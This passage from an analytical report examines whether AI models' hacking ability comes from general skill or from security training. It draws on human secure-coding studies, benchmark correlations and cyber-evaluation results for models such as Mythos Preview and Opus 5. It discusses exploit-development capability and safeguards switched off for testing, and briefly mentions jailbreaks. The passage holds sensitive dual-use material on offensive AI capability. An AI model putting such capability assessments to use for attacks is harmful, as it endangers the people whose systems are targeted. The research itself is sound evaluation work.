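The researchers' other predictors are evidence against general programming skill as the explanation. Years of programming experience, the number of languages a team knew and knowledge of C all dropped out of the final model for security bugs. Years of experience stayed in the model for the total breaking score, which also counts ordinary bugs, but fell just short of statistical significance. Experience may thus have helped teams find bugs in general more than security bugs, although a variable can also drop out because the data are too noisy to detect its effect.

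Good scores for building didn't guarantee security either. Programs in C or C++ ran faster and earned over 100 points more in the first phase than programs in other languages. But other teams found security bugs in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs, and the odds of such a bug were about 11 times those for programs in safer, statically typed languages such as Java or Go. This is mostly because C and C++ let a program write outside its own memory. When Ruef and colleagues stopped counting crashes as security bugs, the difference between languages was no longer significant.

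*A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) uses the contest programs to study the mistakes developers make. It distinguishes between failing to implement a protection, misunderstanding one, and making a simple slip. Votipka concludes that developers struggled to understand complex security concepts and did not recognize how subtle design decisions could create vulnerabilities. The teams knew that others would attack their programs and that they would lose points for every flaw, so forgetting about security can't explain the misunderstandings.

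### What a reminder can fix

Password storage is a good test of whether programmers think of security unprompted, because the right solution is well known. A website should store each password only in a scrambled form that a thief who copies the database can't easily reverse. Users can't tell if a site stores the password itself, because the site works just as well for them.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) began a series of experiments on password storage with computer science students at the University of Bonn. The researchers told half the students that the study was about the usability of a programming interface, and told the other half to store the passwords securely. In the second round of 40 students, 14 of the 20 who were told to store passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the other 20.

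Students in a laboratory know that nobody will use their website, so they may have skipped protections they would have added in a real job. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) therefore repeated the study with freelance developers. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, an article on a security vendor's site, reports that a significant proportion of the freelancers did not store passwords securely unless the client asked. Some failed to do so even when asked, and many methods that freelancers believed to be secure fell well short of best practice.

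A programmer may write insecure code because they weren't thinking about security or because they lack the skill to make it secure. Nobody could tell which from the finished code alone, but asking for security separates the two cases. A programmer who stores passwords properly as soon as the client mentions security already had the skill, while one who still produces something unsafe lacks it.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) separates the failures more carefully, using a code review experiment. The researchers recruited 146 people online, 105 of them with at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java that let employees buy vacation days. The researchers hid one of two vulnerabilities in the code and told participants only that the study was about code review.

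In one version, the program pasted an employee number from the user straight into a database query. Someone who enters query code instead of a number can change what the query does. This attack, SQL injection, appears in textbooks and popular culture. In the other version, the program didn't check that the number of days was positive, so an employee who "buys" minus five days receives money instead of paying it. This flaw has no famous name. To find it, a reviewer has to ask what a dishonest employee might enter, much as a reader of the buffer example had to imagine a hostile sender.

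After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Task | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Password storage, students | 2 of 20 attempted a secure solution | 14 of 20 (different students) |
| Code review, SQL injection | 52 of 80 found it | 13 of the 28 who had missed it |
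| Code review, negative quantity | 14 of 66 found it | 7 of the 52 who had missed it |

After the warning, almost half of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only about one in seven of those who had missed the negative quantity did. In all, 60 participants never found their flaw. The reminder in the password study helped far more, probably because it told students what to protect, while the warning said only that something was wrong somewhere in the code. This difference also matters when testing models, since some prompts, like Heelan's, name the class of flaw to look for.

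The split between skill and attention is approximate. Braz and colleagues had no group that took a second look without a warning, so some of the 20 late finders might have succeeded just by rereading. The second review was also optional, and the only reward for taking part was a $5 donation to charity, so some of the 60 may not have tried hard. Among those who never found the negative quantity, eight explanations mentioned a different bug that the participant had taken for the vulnerability. These participants had found a real fault but misjudged whether an attacker could use it. Curl's maintainers complained of the same mistake in many of the reports from Anthropic's scanner.

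Braz and colleagues planted the other bug deliberately. It was an ordinary error in handling an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 participants found it. If finding bugs and finding vulnerabilities were the same skill, the people who found this bug should also have been more likely to find the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues detected no such relationship, in either version of the code or in both combined. Of the results in the human studies, this is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a vulnerability is just another bug. But each person had only one bug and one vulnerability to find, so luck plays a large part, and a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

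Years of professional or Java experience did not predict who found the vulnerability in the first review either. How often people reviewed code did, and so did whether they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing it. Reviewing code is general practice and considering vulnerabilities is specific to security, so this result fits the mixed view better than the other two.

### The security mindset

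Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, popularized the term "security mindset" for the idea that attackers think differently from engineers. Engineers think about how to make something work, while people with the security mindset also habitually think about how to make it fail.

Programmers' default habits do seem to differ in this way. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers, most of them working on software where security matters, about what they focus on when reviewing code. Only 9 mentioned security, but once the survey brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have exaggerated, since few people like to admit ignoring security, but others may consider it in principle and forget it when they are busy. One participant in the vacation experiment described how their approach changed between reviews: "in the second review I was actively looking for security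 flaws."

A mindset in this sense is largely a matter of attention, and an instruction can partly replace it. The negative-quantity result suggests that more than mindset separates hackers from programmers, because otherwise telling a programmer to think like an attacker would close most of the gap. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) also suggests this. It examined manual reviews of web applications containing SQL injection flaws. The stated focus of the reviews was security, yet Braz and colleagues describe their effectiveness as relatively low.

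### What hackers know that testers don't

Votipka compared how experts and non-experts search for vulnerabilities, in research that also appeared in 2018 as *Hackers vs. Testers*. Testers are a useful comparison because they look for faults for a living, so they share hackers' interest in making programs fail. Votipka used cognitive task analysis, an interview method in which people explain step by step how they carry out a task and make decisions.

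Hackers and testers described the same process, but they differed in the variety of security experiences that informed their searches. This counts against the strong version of the mindset claim, because hackers don't seem to have a way of working that testers lack. Hackers have seen more kinds of flaw, so the same step, such as reading a function that handles user input, brings more possibilities to mind.

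Votipka also examines knowledge of the underlying system, access to the development process, and motivation. System knowledge means understanding what happens beneath the code a person is reading, such as knowing, in the buffer example, that a 32-bit product wraps around to a small number. Access to the development process can favor testers, who may be able to ask a colleague what a function is supposed to do when an outsider would have to work it out from the program. People who enjoy breaking software are motivated to spend more time on it, so some of the experts' advantage may come from who chooses to become an expert. Interviews can't measure how much each factor contributes, and people don't always describe their own work accurately.

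Votipka concludes that finding vulnerabilities requires exposure to them and a deep understanding of them. People therefore seem to carry over the search procedure from ordinary testing, but to get the knowledge that makes it productive from security work. This is close to the targeted-training view, except that people learn from long experience rather than a training run.

It is harder to say how long a programmer needs to acquire that knowledge. Most of the contestants in Build It, Break It, Fix It had just finished four online courses, covering software security, cryptography, usable security and hardware security. Parker and colleagues tested whether these teams found more security bugs than teams of university students with less training, but they also dropped this variable from their final model. The student teams were few and differed in other ways, so the study could have missed an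 effect of the courses. In the vacation experiment, people who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection, but courses were not a significant predictor when the analysis covered both flaws and controlled for other factors. Courses may teach people to recognize well-known attacks but not prepare them for flaws that have no established name.

Years of writing software don't seem to teach programmers much about attacks on their own. Dark Reading's *Study* (2013) describes a secure coding quiz that the services firm Denim Group gave to about 600 application developers, most of whom had received fewer than three days of security training. The average score was 59%, and developers with more than seven years of experience did no better than others. However, the 15-question quiz measured knowledge about security, not the ability to find flaws.

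Whether hackers make good programmers has received much less attention. The contests did not recruit professional hackers, and the 146 reviewers in the vacation experiment included only one penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems) and one bug bounty hunter. Hackers need to program, because an exploit is itself a program, often an intricate one. But an exploit may only have to work once, against one target, and nobody has to maintain it for years. Someone who writes good exploits may therefore not be good at designing a large system that other people can understand and extend.

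### Why models may differ from people

Somebody who spends ten years building web applications has little time left to study how attackers break them, so few people learn to do both well, even if both draw on the same abilities. A language model doesn't have to choose, because it reads both programming manuals and exploit write-ups in pretraining. It could therefore already have much of what separates Votipka's hackers from the testers, even if its developer never gave it a security task. If so, the finding that human programmers need security experience is weak evidence that models need security training.

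Reading about attacks may not fully replace experience of them, though. In the vacation experiment, habits predicted success better than courses did, and the models that Fort tested could describe a classic attack and still misread the code in front of them. If what they lack is practice at checking an idea against a real program, a model can get some of that from ordinary debugging, but studies of people can't show how much more it would gain from security tasks.

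Attention is a much smaller obstacle for a model than for a person, because a prompt can remind the model to consider attackers at every file, without the boredom or hurry that affects people. The mistakes that people avoid when reminded should therefore matter little when someone deliberately uses a model to search for flaws, and more when the model writes software for a customer who never mentions security.

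One failed run is also weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw. A human reviewer who has missed a flaw twice will probably miss it a third time. But o3, which found a known flaw in only 8 of 100 runs in Heelan's test, would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once in 50 runs if the runs are independent, though someone would still have to sort out the false reports. A comparison of models with and without a reminder would therefore need many runs of each task. If a model misses a flaw in a thousand runs with the reminder, it probably lacks the skill to find it.

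## Do models that score higher in general also score higher on cyber tests?

Across the hundreds of AI models that have taken the same tests, those that do well at mathematics, reasoning and programming also do well at hacking, and the correlation is strong. On its own, this is weak evidence for the byproduct view, because AI models have improved at nearly everything over the same few years.

### How closely scores move together

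Rank correlation is the usual measure of how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as a second coding test would.

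Epoch AI's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the study has no separate figure for cyber tests. The study also counted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. If five models were ranked at random on both tests, the correlation would be 0.9 or higher about once in 24 tries, so the result for any single pair could be misleading. A median over 136 pairs is much steadier. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) supports Epoch AI's finding with a far larger data set. It analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related.

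An earlier study did include a cyber test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which AI safety tests measure anything other than general ability. To measure general ability, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks and found the weighted sum that varied most from model to model (the first principal component). It captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores. They then correlated it with each safety test, including the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The correlation between general ability and cyber knowledge was 0.86. The paper reports it as negative because it counts knowing more as less safe.

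For comparison, pairs of general benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. A test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test, because combining scores averages out some of the noise, so the 0.86 correlation doesn't mean that cyber knowledge is unusually general. But it also gives no sign that cyber knowledge is a separate ability, and the method can detect one. For example, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) correlated with general ability at between −0.28 and −0.43.

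WMDP is a security quiz that tests what a model knows about attacks, which is very different from carrying one out. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for both. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 83% of the quiz questions correctly but solved none of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. The best model in the comparison scored only about 12 points higher on the quiz but solved ten tasks.

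The lab tested 18 models on Cybench and on 11 general benchmarks. Three models appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off, which makes 21 entries. The following are ordinary correlations calculated from the lab's published scores.

| General benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Everyday jobs that require browsing, files and tools | 0.89 |
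| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.85 |
| BigCodeBench | Practical programming with software libraries | 0.74 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 0.69 |
| USACO | Programming olympiad problems | 0.63 |

Hacking scores correlate more strongly with tool use and science scores than with programming scores. This fits the byproduct view, whose defenders attribute hacking ability to reasoning and autonomy as well as coding, better than it fits the idea that hacking is just a form of coding. The order of the rows is uncertain, though. With only 21 entries, the true correlation for LiveCodeBench, measured at 0.69, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.86. Each model also attempted each Cybench task only once, and one more success would raise its score by 2.5 points.

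### A single number for general ability

Comparing a model's cyber score with its general ability requires a measure of general ability that works for models released years apart, which often have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most widely used one. It assumes that each model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then predicts the model's score on that benchmark:

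predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, one 10 points above should score 88%, and one 20 points above should score 98%. Beyond that, the benchmark is saturated and barely distinguishes between models.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a program adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI describes this as stitching benchmarks together through the models that were tested on more than one. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. On a newer benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%. If both slopes are 0.2, B's ability is 10 points above A's, the newer benchmark's difficulty is 5 points above B's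 ability, and C's ability is 5 points above that difficulty. C's ability is therefore 20 points above A's, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI sets the general score's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, of which only Cybench and ExploitBench are dedicated cyber tests. A model's general score therefore depends very little on how well it hacks, so it is reasonable to compare the score with hacking ability.

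The Cyber-ECI uses the same curve. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a first fit combines general and cyber benchmarks to estimate each cyber benchmark's difficulty and slope. A second fit keeps those values fixed and estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. A model that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the Cyber-ECI does as well on cyber tests as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

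This method puts cyber and general ability on one scale. Its first fit estimates the difficulty of a cyber benchmark partly from the general ability of the models that took it, so the two indices rise at the same overall pace by construction. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the domain versions to judge whether one field is progressing faster than another over the long term. They can still show a sudden jump, or a family of models that does better in one field than its general score predicts.

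Even if a single measure of general capability predicted benchmark scores perfectly, the fit would not explain why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want models that can do everything. Both would produce about the same benchmark scores. The view that hacking ability is a byproduct of general skill assumes the deep explanation, and the view that it comes from targeted training assumes the contingent one.

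The same analysis found a small sign that models' strengths depend partly on their developers' priorities. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variation in the scores, and a second, much weaker one was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at using computers and tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern in the domain indices, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The effect of a developer's priorities can evidently last for several generations of models, and security could be one of them.

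If hacking ability comes from coding skill, Claude models should do better on cyber tests than their general scores predict, as they do on software engineering tests. But they could also do so because Anthropic trained them more on security than its competitors trained theirs. It would be harder to reconcile a worse-than-predicted result with the view that hacking ability is a byproduct of coding skill.

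### Why a shared trend misleads

Two abilities that both improve over time can correlate almost perfectly even if neither affects the other. The following table gives invented scores for six models released one after another. Each model tends to score 10 points higher than the last on both a general test and a cyber test. The last two columns show how far each model is above or below that trend.

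| Release | General score | Cyber score | General, relative to trend | Cyber, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 40 | 39 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 49 | 52 | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | 61 | 59 | +1 | −1 |

The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.995, and their rank correlation is exactly 1 because both tests rank the models in order of release. But the correlation between the last two columns is zero, because their row-by-row products (1, 2, 0, 0, −2 and −1) add up to zero. For example, knowing that the fifth model was slightly weak in general for its date would have given no reason to expect its unusually good cyber score.

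Epoch AI raises this problem about its own correlations. One benchmark it uses, METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could much more easily differ from those of other tests.

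Model size can mislead in the same way as time. The models that Ren and colleagues tested ranged from half a billion parameters to hundreds of times that size, and larger models tend to know more about every subject, including attacks. The correlation between cyber knowledge and training compute was also 0.86. Shanghai AI Lab's models came out within about a year of each other, which weakens the time trend, but they ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters.

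A more informative question is therefore whether models that are unusually good in general for their date are also unusually good at cyber tasks. The byproduct view predicts that they are, while the targeted-training view predicts that how far a model falls above or below the cyber trend depends mostly on how much security training it had.

However, if general ability does produce hacking ability and both grow steadily, removing the trend removes most of the effect. The remaining differences are small and measurement error can easily hide them, so a correlation of zero among six models would not refute the byproduct view. The best test cases are models far above or below the general trend, where the difference is larger than the measurement error.

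### Two models ahead of their date

In its June 2026 survey, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and fitted a straight trend line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but their intervals overlap, so the 4-month gap between them is uncertain.

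Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own collection of 405 Ethereum contracts that were exploited between 2020 and 2025, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability the company tested from it. The lead is therefore mostly in exploitation, and it provides little evidence about the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities.

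The byproduct view can explain the whole lead only if Mythos Preview is about as far ahead in general ability as in hacking. Epoch AI finds that the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 7 months correspond to about 8 points and 3 months to between 3 and 4. If Mythos Preview was about 8 points above the general trend at release, its general ability is enough to explain its hacking results. If it was only 2 or 3 points above, something else must account for most of its lead, and security training would be an obvious candidate.

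Epoch AI's survey compares the models only on cyber tests, so this comparison also requires their general scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a general score. According to the *Domain-specific ECI* documentation, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, an unfinished version that some testers received, has a cyber score but no general one.

The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, while the version Anthropic released in April was much better at developing exploits. Further training evidently made the model a better hacker, but that training could have consisted of coding tasks, security tasks or both. If someone also compared the two versions on general tests, a large gain in hacking with hardly any general gain would point to security tasks.

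The best-known argument that uses these scores to support the byproduct view is based on AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. AISI gave the models 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 reached 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish the simulated network "The Last Ones", succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

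The Decoder reports that AISI sees these results as part of a wider trend of hacking ability increasingly emerging from general gains in autonomy and programming, without explicit training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a more cautious claim, that further increases could follow quickly if hacking ability is a byproduct of such gains. The conditional claim is easier to defend because testing a finished model doesn't reveal which part of its training produced its abilities.

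Two companies with separate staff and training programs reached almost the same level of hacking ability within weeks of each other. This is some evidence that the level depended on general abilities, which all leading developers are improving, because specialized efforts planned separately would be unlikely to produce such similar results at nearly the same time.

But a common incentive could also explain the timing. Security tasks have clear automatic checks, and both companies sell coding tools and knew that customers wanted help finding and fixing flaws. They could easily have increased their security training in the same year. We can't tell from the timing whether they did without comparing them to a third company that had equally good general models but left out the security training.

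The two companies' models also matched partly because this comparison used the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The later one finished "The Last Ones" twice as often. The match is therefore a weaker argument than it seemed in the spring, although an equally large lead in general ability would explain the gap without any difference in security training.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in most fields. In July 2026 AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI has estimated that they are about four months behind in general. The low end of AISI's range matches Epoch AI's figure, so the two estimates are compatible with hacking ability rising in step with general ability.

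If the cyber lag is longer, the developers of open-weight models may do less security training. Epoch AI notes some evidence for another explanation, that these developers tune their models more aggressively to popular benchmarks. That would inflate their general scores and make their general lag look shorter than it is. Less familiar cyber tests would then show the true lag, and the extra months would not be due to a difference in security training.

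### Models with similar general scores

A second way to remove the trend is to compare the cyber scores of models with about the same general ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark seem to show a large difference. Both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole operations, while Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. In the table Google published when it released Gemini 3, the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks, so general weakness alone can't explain its zero. Muse Spark came out in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its release date doesn't explain its zero either.

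Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different companies are comparable. But Anthropic has published two different scores for Mythos 5, so some caution is still needed when comparing them.

The scoring method also exaggerates differences. CyScenarioBench counts only complete runs, so a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. In an invented example, an attack has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would complete the attack in 29% of runs. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would complete it in about 1%, which a tester who makes only a few dozen runs would often record as zero. A moderate difference in general reliability could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between Muse Spark and Mythos Preview.

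The zero scores would be strong evidence against the byproduct view only if the models had matched a model that hacked successfully on other long tasks with all-or-nothing scoring. Leading on nineteen benchmarks doesn't show this, because a model can lead on many short tests without being reliable over hours of work. Gemini 3 Pro also came out about five months before Mythos Preview, during a period of rapid progress.

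The Shanghai AI Lab scores let us compare more closely matched models, though these models are from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind today's best. Four entries score between 86 and 91% on LiveCodeBench but solve between two and nine Cybench tasks.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GAIA | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 57.6% | 13.3% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.0% | 54.0% | 8.5% | 4 |
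| Qwen3-32B | 90.8% | 68.2% | 26.1% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.1% | 75.8% | 60.0% | 9 |

Skill at programming contests was not enough to make these models good at hacking. The two that solved more tasks also did better at science questions and at using tools, as the byproduct view would predict. OpenAI's GPT-4o fits that view less well. It solved seven tasks with a LiveCodeBench score of only 51.0%, while Llama 3.1 405B, with similar programming and science scores, solved one. GPT-4o's GAIA score was almost three times Llama's, which could explain the difference, but so could security material in its training. Some models may also have been trained on write-ups of the Cybench tasks, which all come from public competitions.

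### Does more reasoning make a better hacker?

Some models can answer either directly or after long step-by-step reasoning. Comparing the two modes removes the time trend, because the model, its release date and its security knowledge stay the same. If general reasoning contributes to hacking ability, the reasoning mode should solve more cyber tasks.

Two research groups reached opposite conclusions in 2025 about whether reasoning helps models on cyber tests. Shanghai AI Lab found that it does. Its Cybench results include three models tested with and without reasoning, and two pairs that each consist of a standard model and a closely related model trained for reasoning.

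| Standard | Tasks solved (of 40) | Reasoning | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 2 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | QwQ-32B | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 |

The reasoning version solved more tasks in all five pairs, with a total of 32 against 15. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be luck, but luck is less likely to explain gains in all five pairs. The benefit also differed between models. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's LiveCodeBench score by 24 points but added only one solved Cybench task.

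*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté et al., 2025) concluded that reasoning models do not outperform their non-reasoning counterparts on cyber tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.65 overall without extended reasoning and 78.40 with it. This comparison is safer than those involving several OpenAI reasoning models, whose printed overall scores don't match the averages of their individual results. For example, o4-mini's results average 59.4, but its printed score is 50.8.

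The overall score is the plain average of eight tests, and one of them accounts for almost all of the difference between the two versions of Claude. On the other seven, small gains and losses nearly cancel out. In that one test, a simulated network with an irregular layout, Claude took over every machine without extended reasoning but an average of 77% of them with it. This result comes from five runs of a text-based game in which the model picks from three types of action.

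Most of those seven tests have little to do with attacking, so a model that was better at hacking would have had little chance to stand out. The tasks are to recognize malicious messages and websites, answer quiz questions, label functions as vulnerable or safe, and repair flawed code. Most models were only slightly better than chance at labelling functions. On the repair test, returning the flawed code unchanged scored higher than any model's repair, because the score measured similarity to the official fix.

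Zhang and colleagues also tried asking nine models to think step by step before acting. On the simulated networks, seven of the nine improved, including GPT-4o, which rose from 56.3% to 73.3%. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 61.1% to 44.5%. The two groups' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do. Both found that reasoning usually helps with tasks that take many steps, and neither found much benefit on quizzes.

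This is better evidence for the byproduct view than a correlation across many models, because switching on the reasoning mode adds no security knowledge. But developers train that mode with reinforcement learning, and the training tasks may have included security problems. If so, part of the gain would come from hacking practice that the model can use only when the mode is on.

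## How well do models hack when cyber tasks are left out of their training?

The most direct way to test whether hacking ability needs security training is to train a model without it. Anthropic says it did this with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and it describes the smaller Sonnet 5 similarly. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws and was far better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting them, though it still produced many fewer exploits than Mythos 5. If Anthropic's account is accurate, general training can give a model substantial hacking ability. It is much harder to tell whether the lack of security training explains the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

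### The leap to Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. The results published with that claim show that the model improved on older models much more at taking full control of programs than at crashing them. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each entry point in the OSS-Fuzz test, which grades crashes from tier 1 to tier 5 (full control of the program's execution). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers, one at tier 3, and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

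The Firefox crashes produced the same pattern. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, but did not complete the exploit.

Skilled prompting doesn't seem to explain the leap in hacking ability. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine. By morning they had a complete, working exploit. The engineers had little security knowledge to add, so it must have come from the model.

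None of this shows how the model acquired the ability. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to general improvements, but they don't report an experiment that tests this, such as training one copy of a model with security tasks and another without. Opus 4.6 also complicates their explanation, because Anthropic had described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Skill at patching therefore doesn't automatically bring skill at exploitation. If exploitation ability is a byproduct of general improvements, it must require a higher level of the same general skills, which Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to reach.

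### Was the leap too uneven to be a byproduct?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who works on training models, offers a different explanation. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model whose developer seriously used reinforcement learning to teach it to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. He bases this on published results, says he has no inside information, and calls the idea highly speculative.

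Millidge notes that Mythos Preview's scores rose enormously on cyber tasks, substantially on programming, and less on most other tasks. He thinks pretraining a larger model brings broad but modest improvements, whereas a large jump in one skill usually comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on that skill. As examples, he cites mathematics and programming olympiads and long software engineering tasks, where scores rose sharply after developers began focusing on them.

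Cyberattacks suit this method so well that Millidge calls them "almost the perfect RLVR task". The web offers an immense variety of software to practice on, and checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic already had the infrastructure for training coding agents, and Millidge thinks it could easily have turned the cyber environments it had built for its safety tests into training tasks.

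Millidge's explanation still gives coding skill an important role. If a model never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. He suggests that Mythos Preview's coding skill let it succeed often enough for training on cyberattacks to work. In this version of the mixed view, general skill makes the improvement possible and security training supplies most of it.

On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues explicitly stated where the abilities came from. Millidge also writes that, as far as he can tell, Anthropic never did, so he doesn't address the statement that most directly contradicts him. Their wording may allow for some security problems among the coding tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the large number of cyber environments Millidge has in mind, unless the statement was misleading.

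His inference from the spike also depends on how the tests are scored. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a moderate gain in skill, as on CyScenarioBench. ExploitBench shows this because it also counts partial progress. The average in the table comes from runs in which the testing software urged the model to keep trying if it stopped early. The number of full exploits includes those runs and an equal number without urging.

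| Model | Average flags captured (of 16) | Runs with a full exploit (of 410) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 |

Opus 5 captured less than twice as many flags as Opus 4.8 but produced about 50 times as many full exploits. Something similar could have happened between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6's near-zero exploit count may have hidden years of partial progress that became visible only when a model could complete the last steps.

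General ability also rose unusually fast with Mythos Preview. Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using internal benchmark results, and found that Mythos Preview shifted the whole trend line upward. After more models had come out, Anthropic concluded that a lasting change of slope fits the scores better than a single jump, according to thezvi. In either case, hacking was not the only ability that improved faster than the earlier trend. The index can't show whether the general gain was large enough to account for the hacking gain.

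Millidge also applies his rule to other spikes. Mythos Preview improved dramatically at a test that requires searching a huge network of random codes inside a long text, and he suspects that Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles. He may be right, but if every spike counts as a sign of targeted training, we can't use spikes to test the rule. Opus 5 offers a better test because, according to Anthropic, it made a leap in hacking even though the company left cyber tasks out of its training.

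### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks in training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, whose system cards it published on May 28 and July 24, 2026. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that any cyber skill the model has "likely comes from general improvements in capability". Opus 4.8 is therefore a natural baseline for measuring what general progress alone can do. Mythos 5, the strongest hacker Anthropic had released by then, is the upper reference point. Anthropic turned its safeguards off for these tests.

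| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap Opus 5 closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
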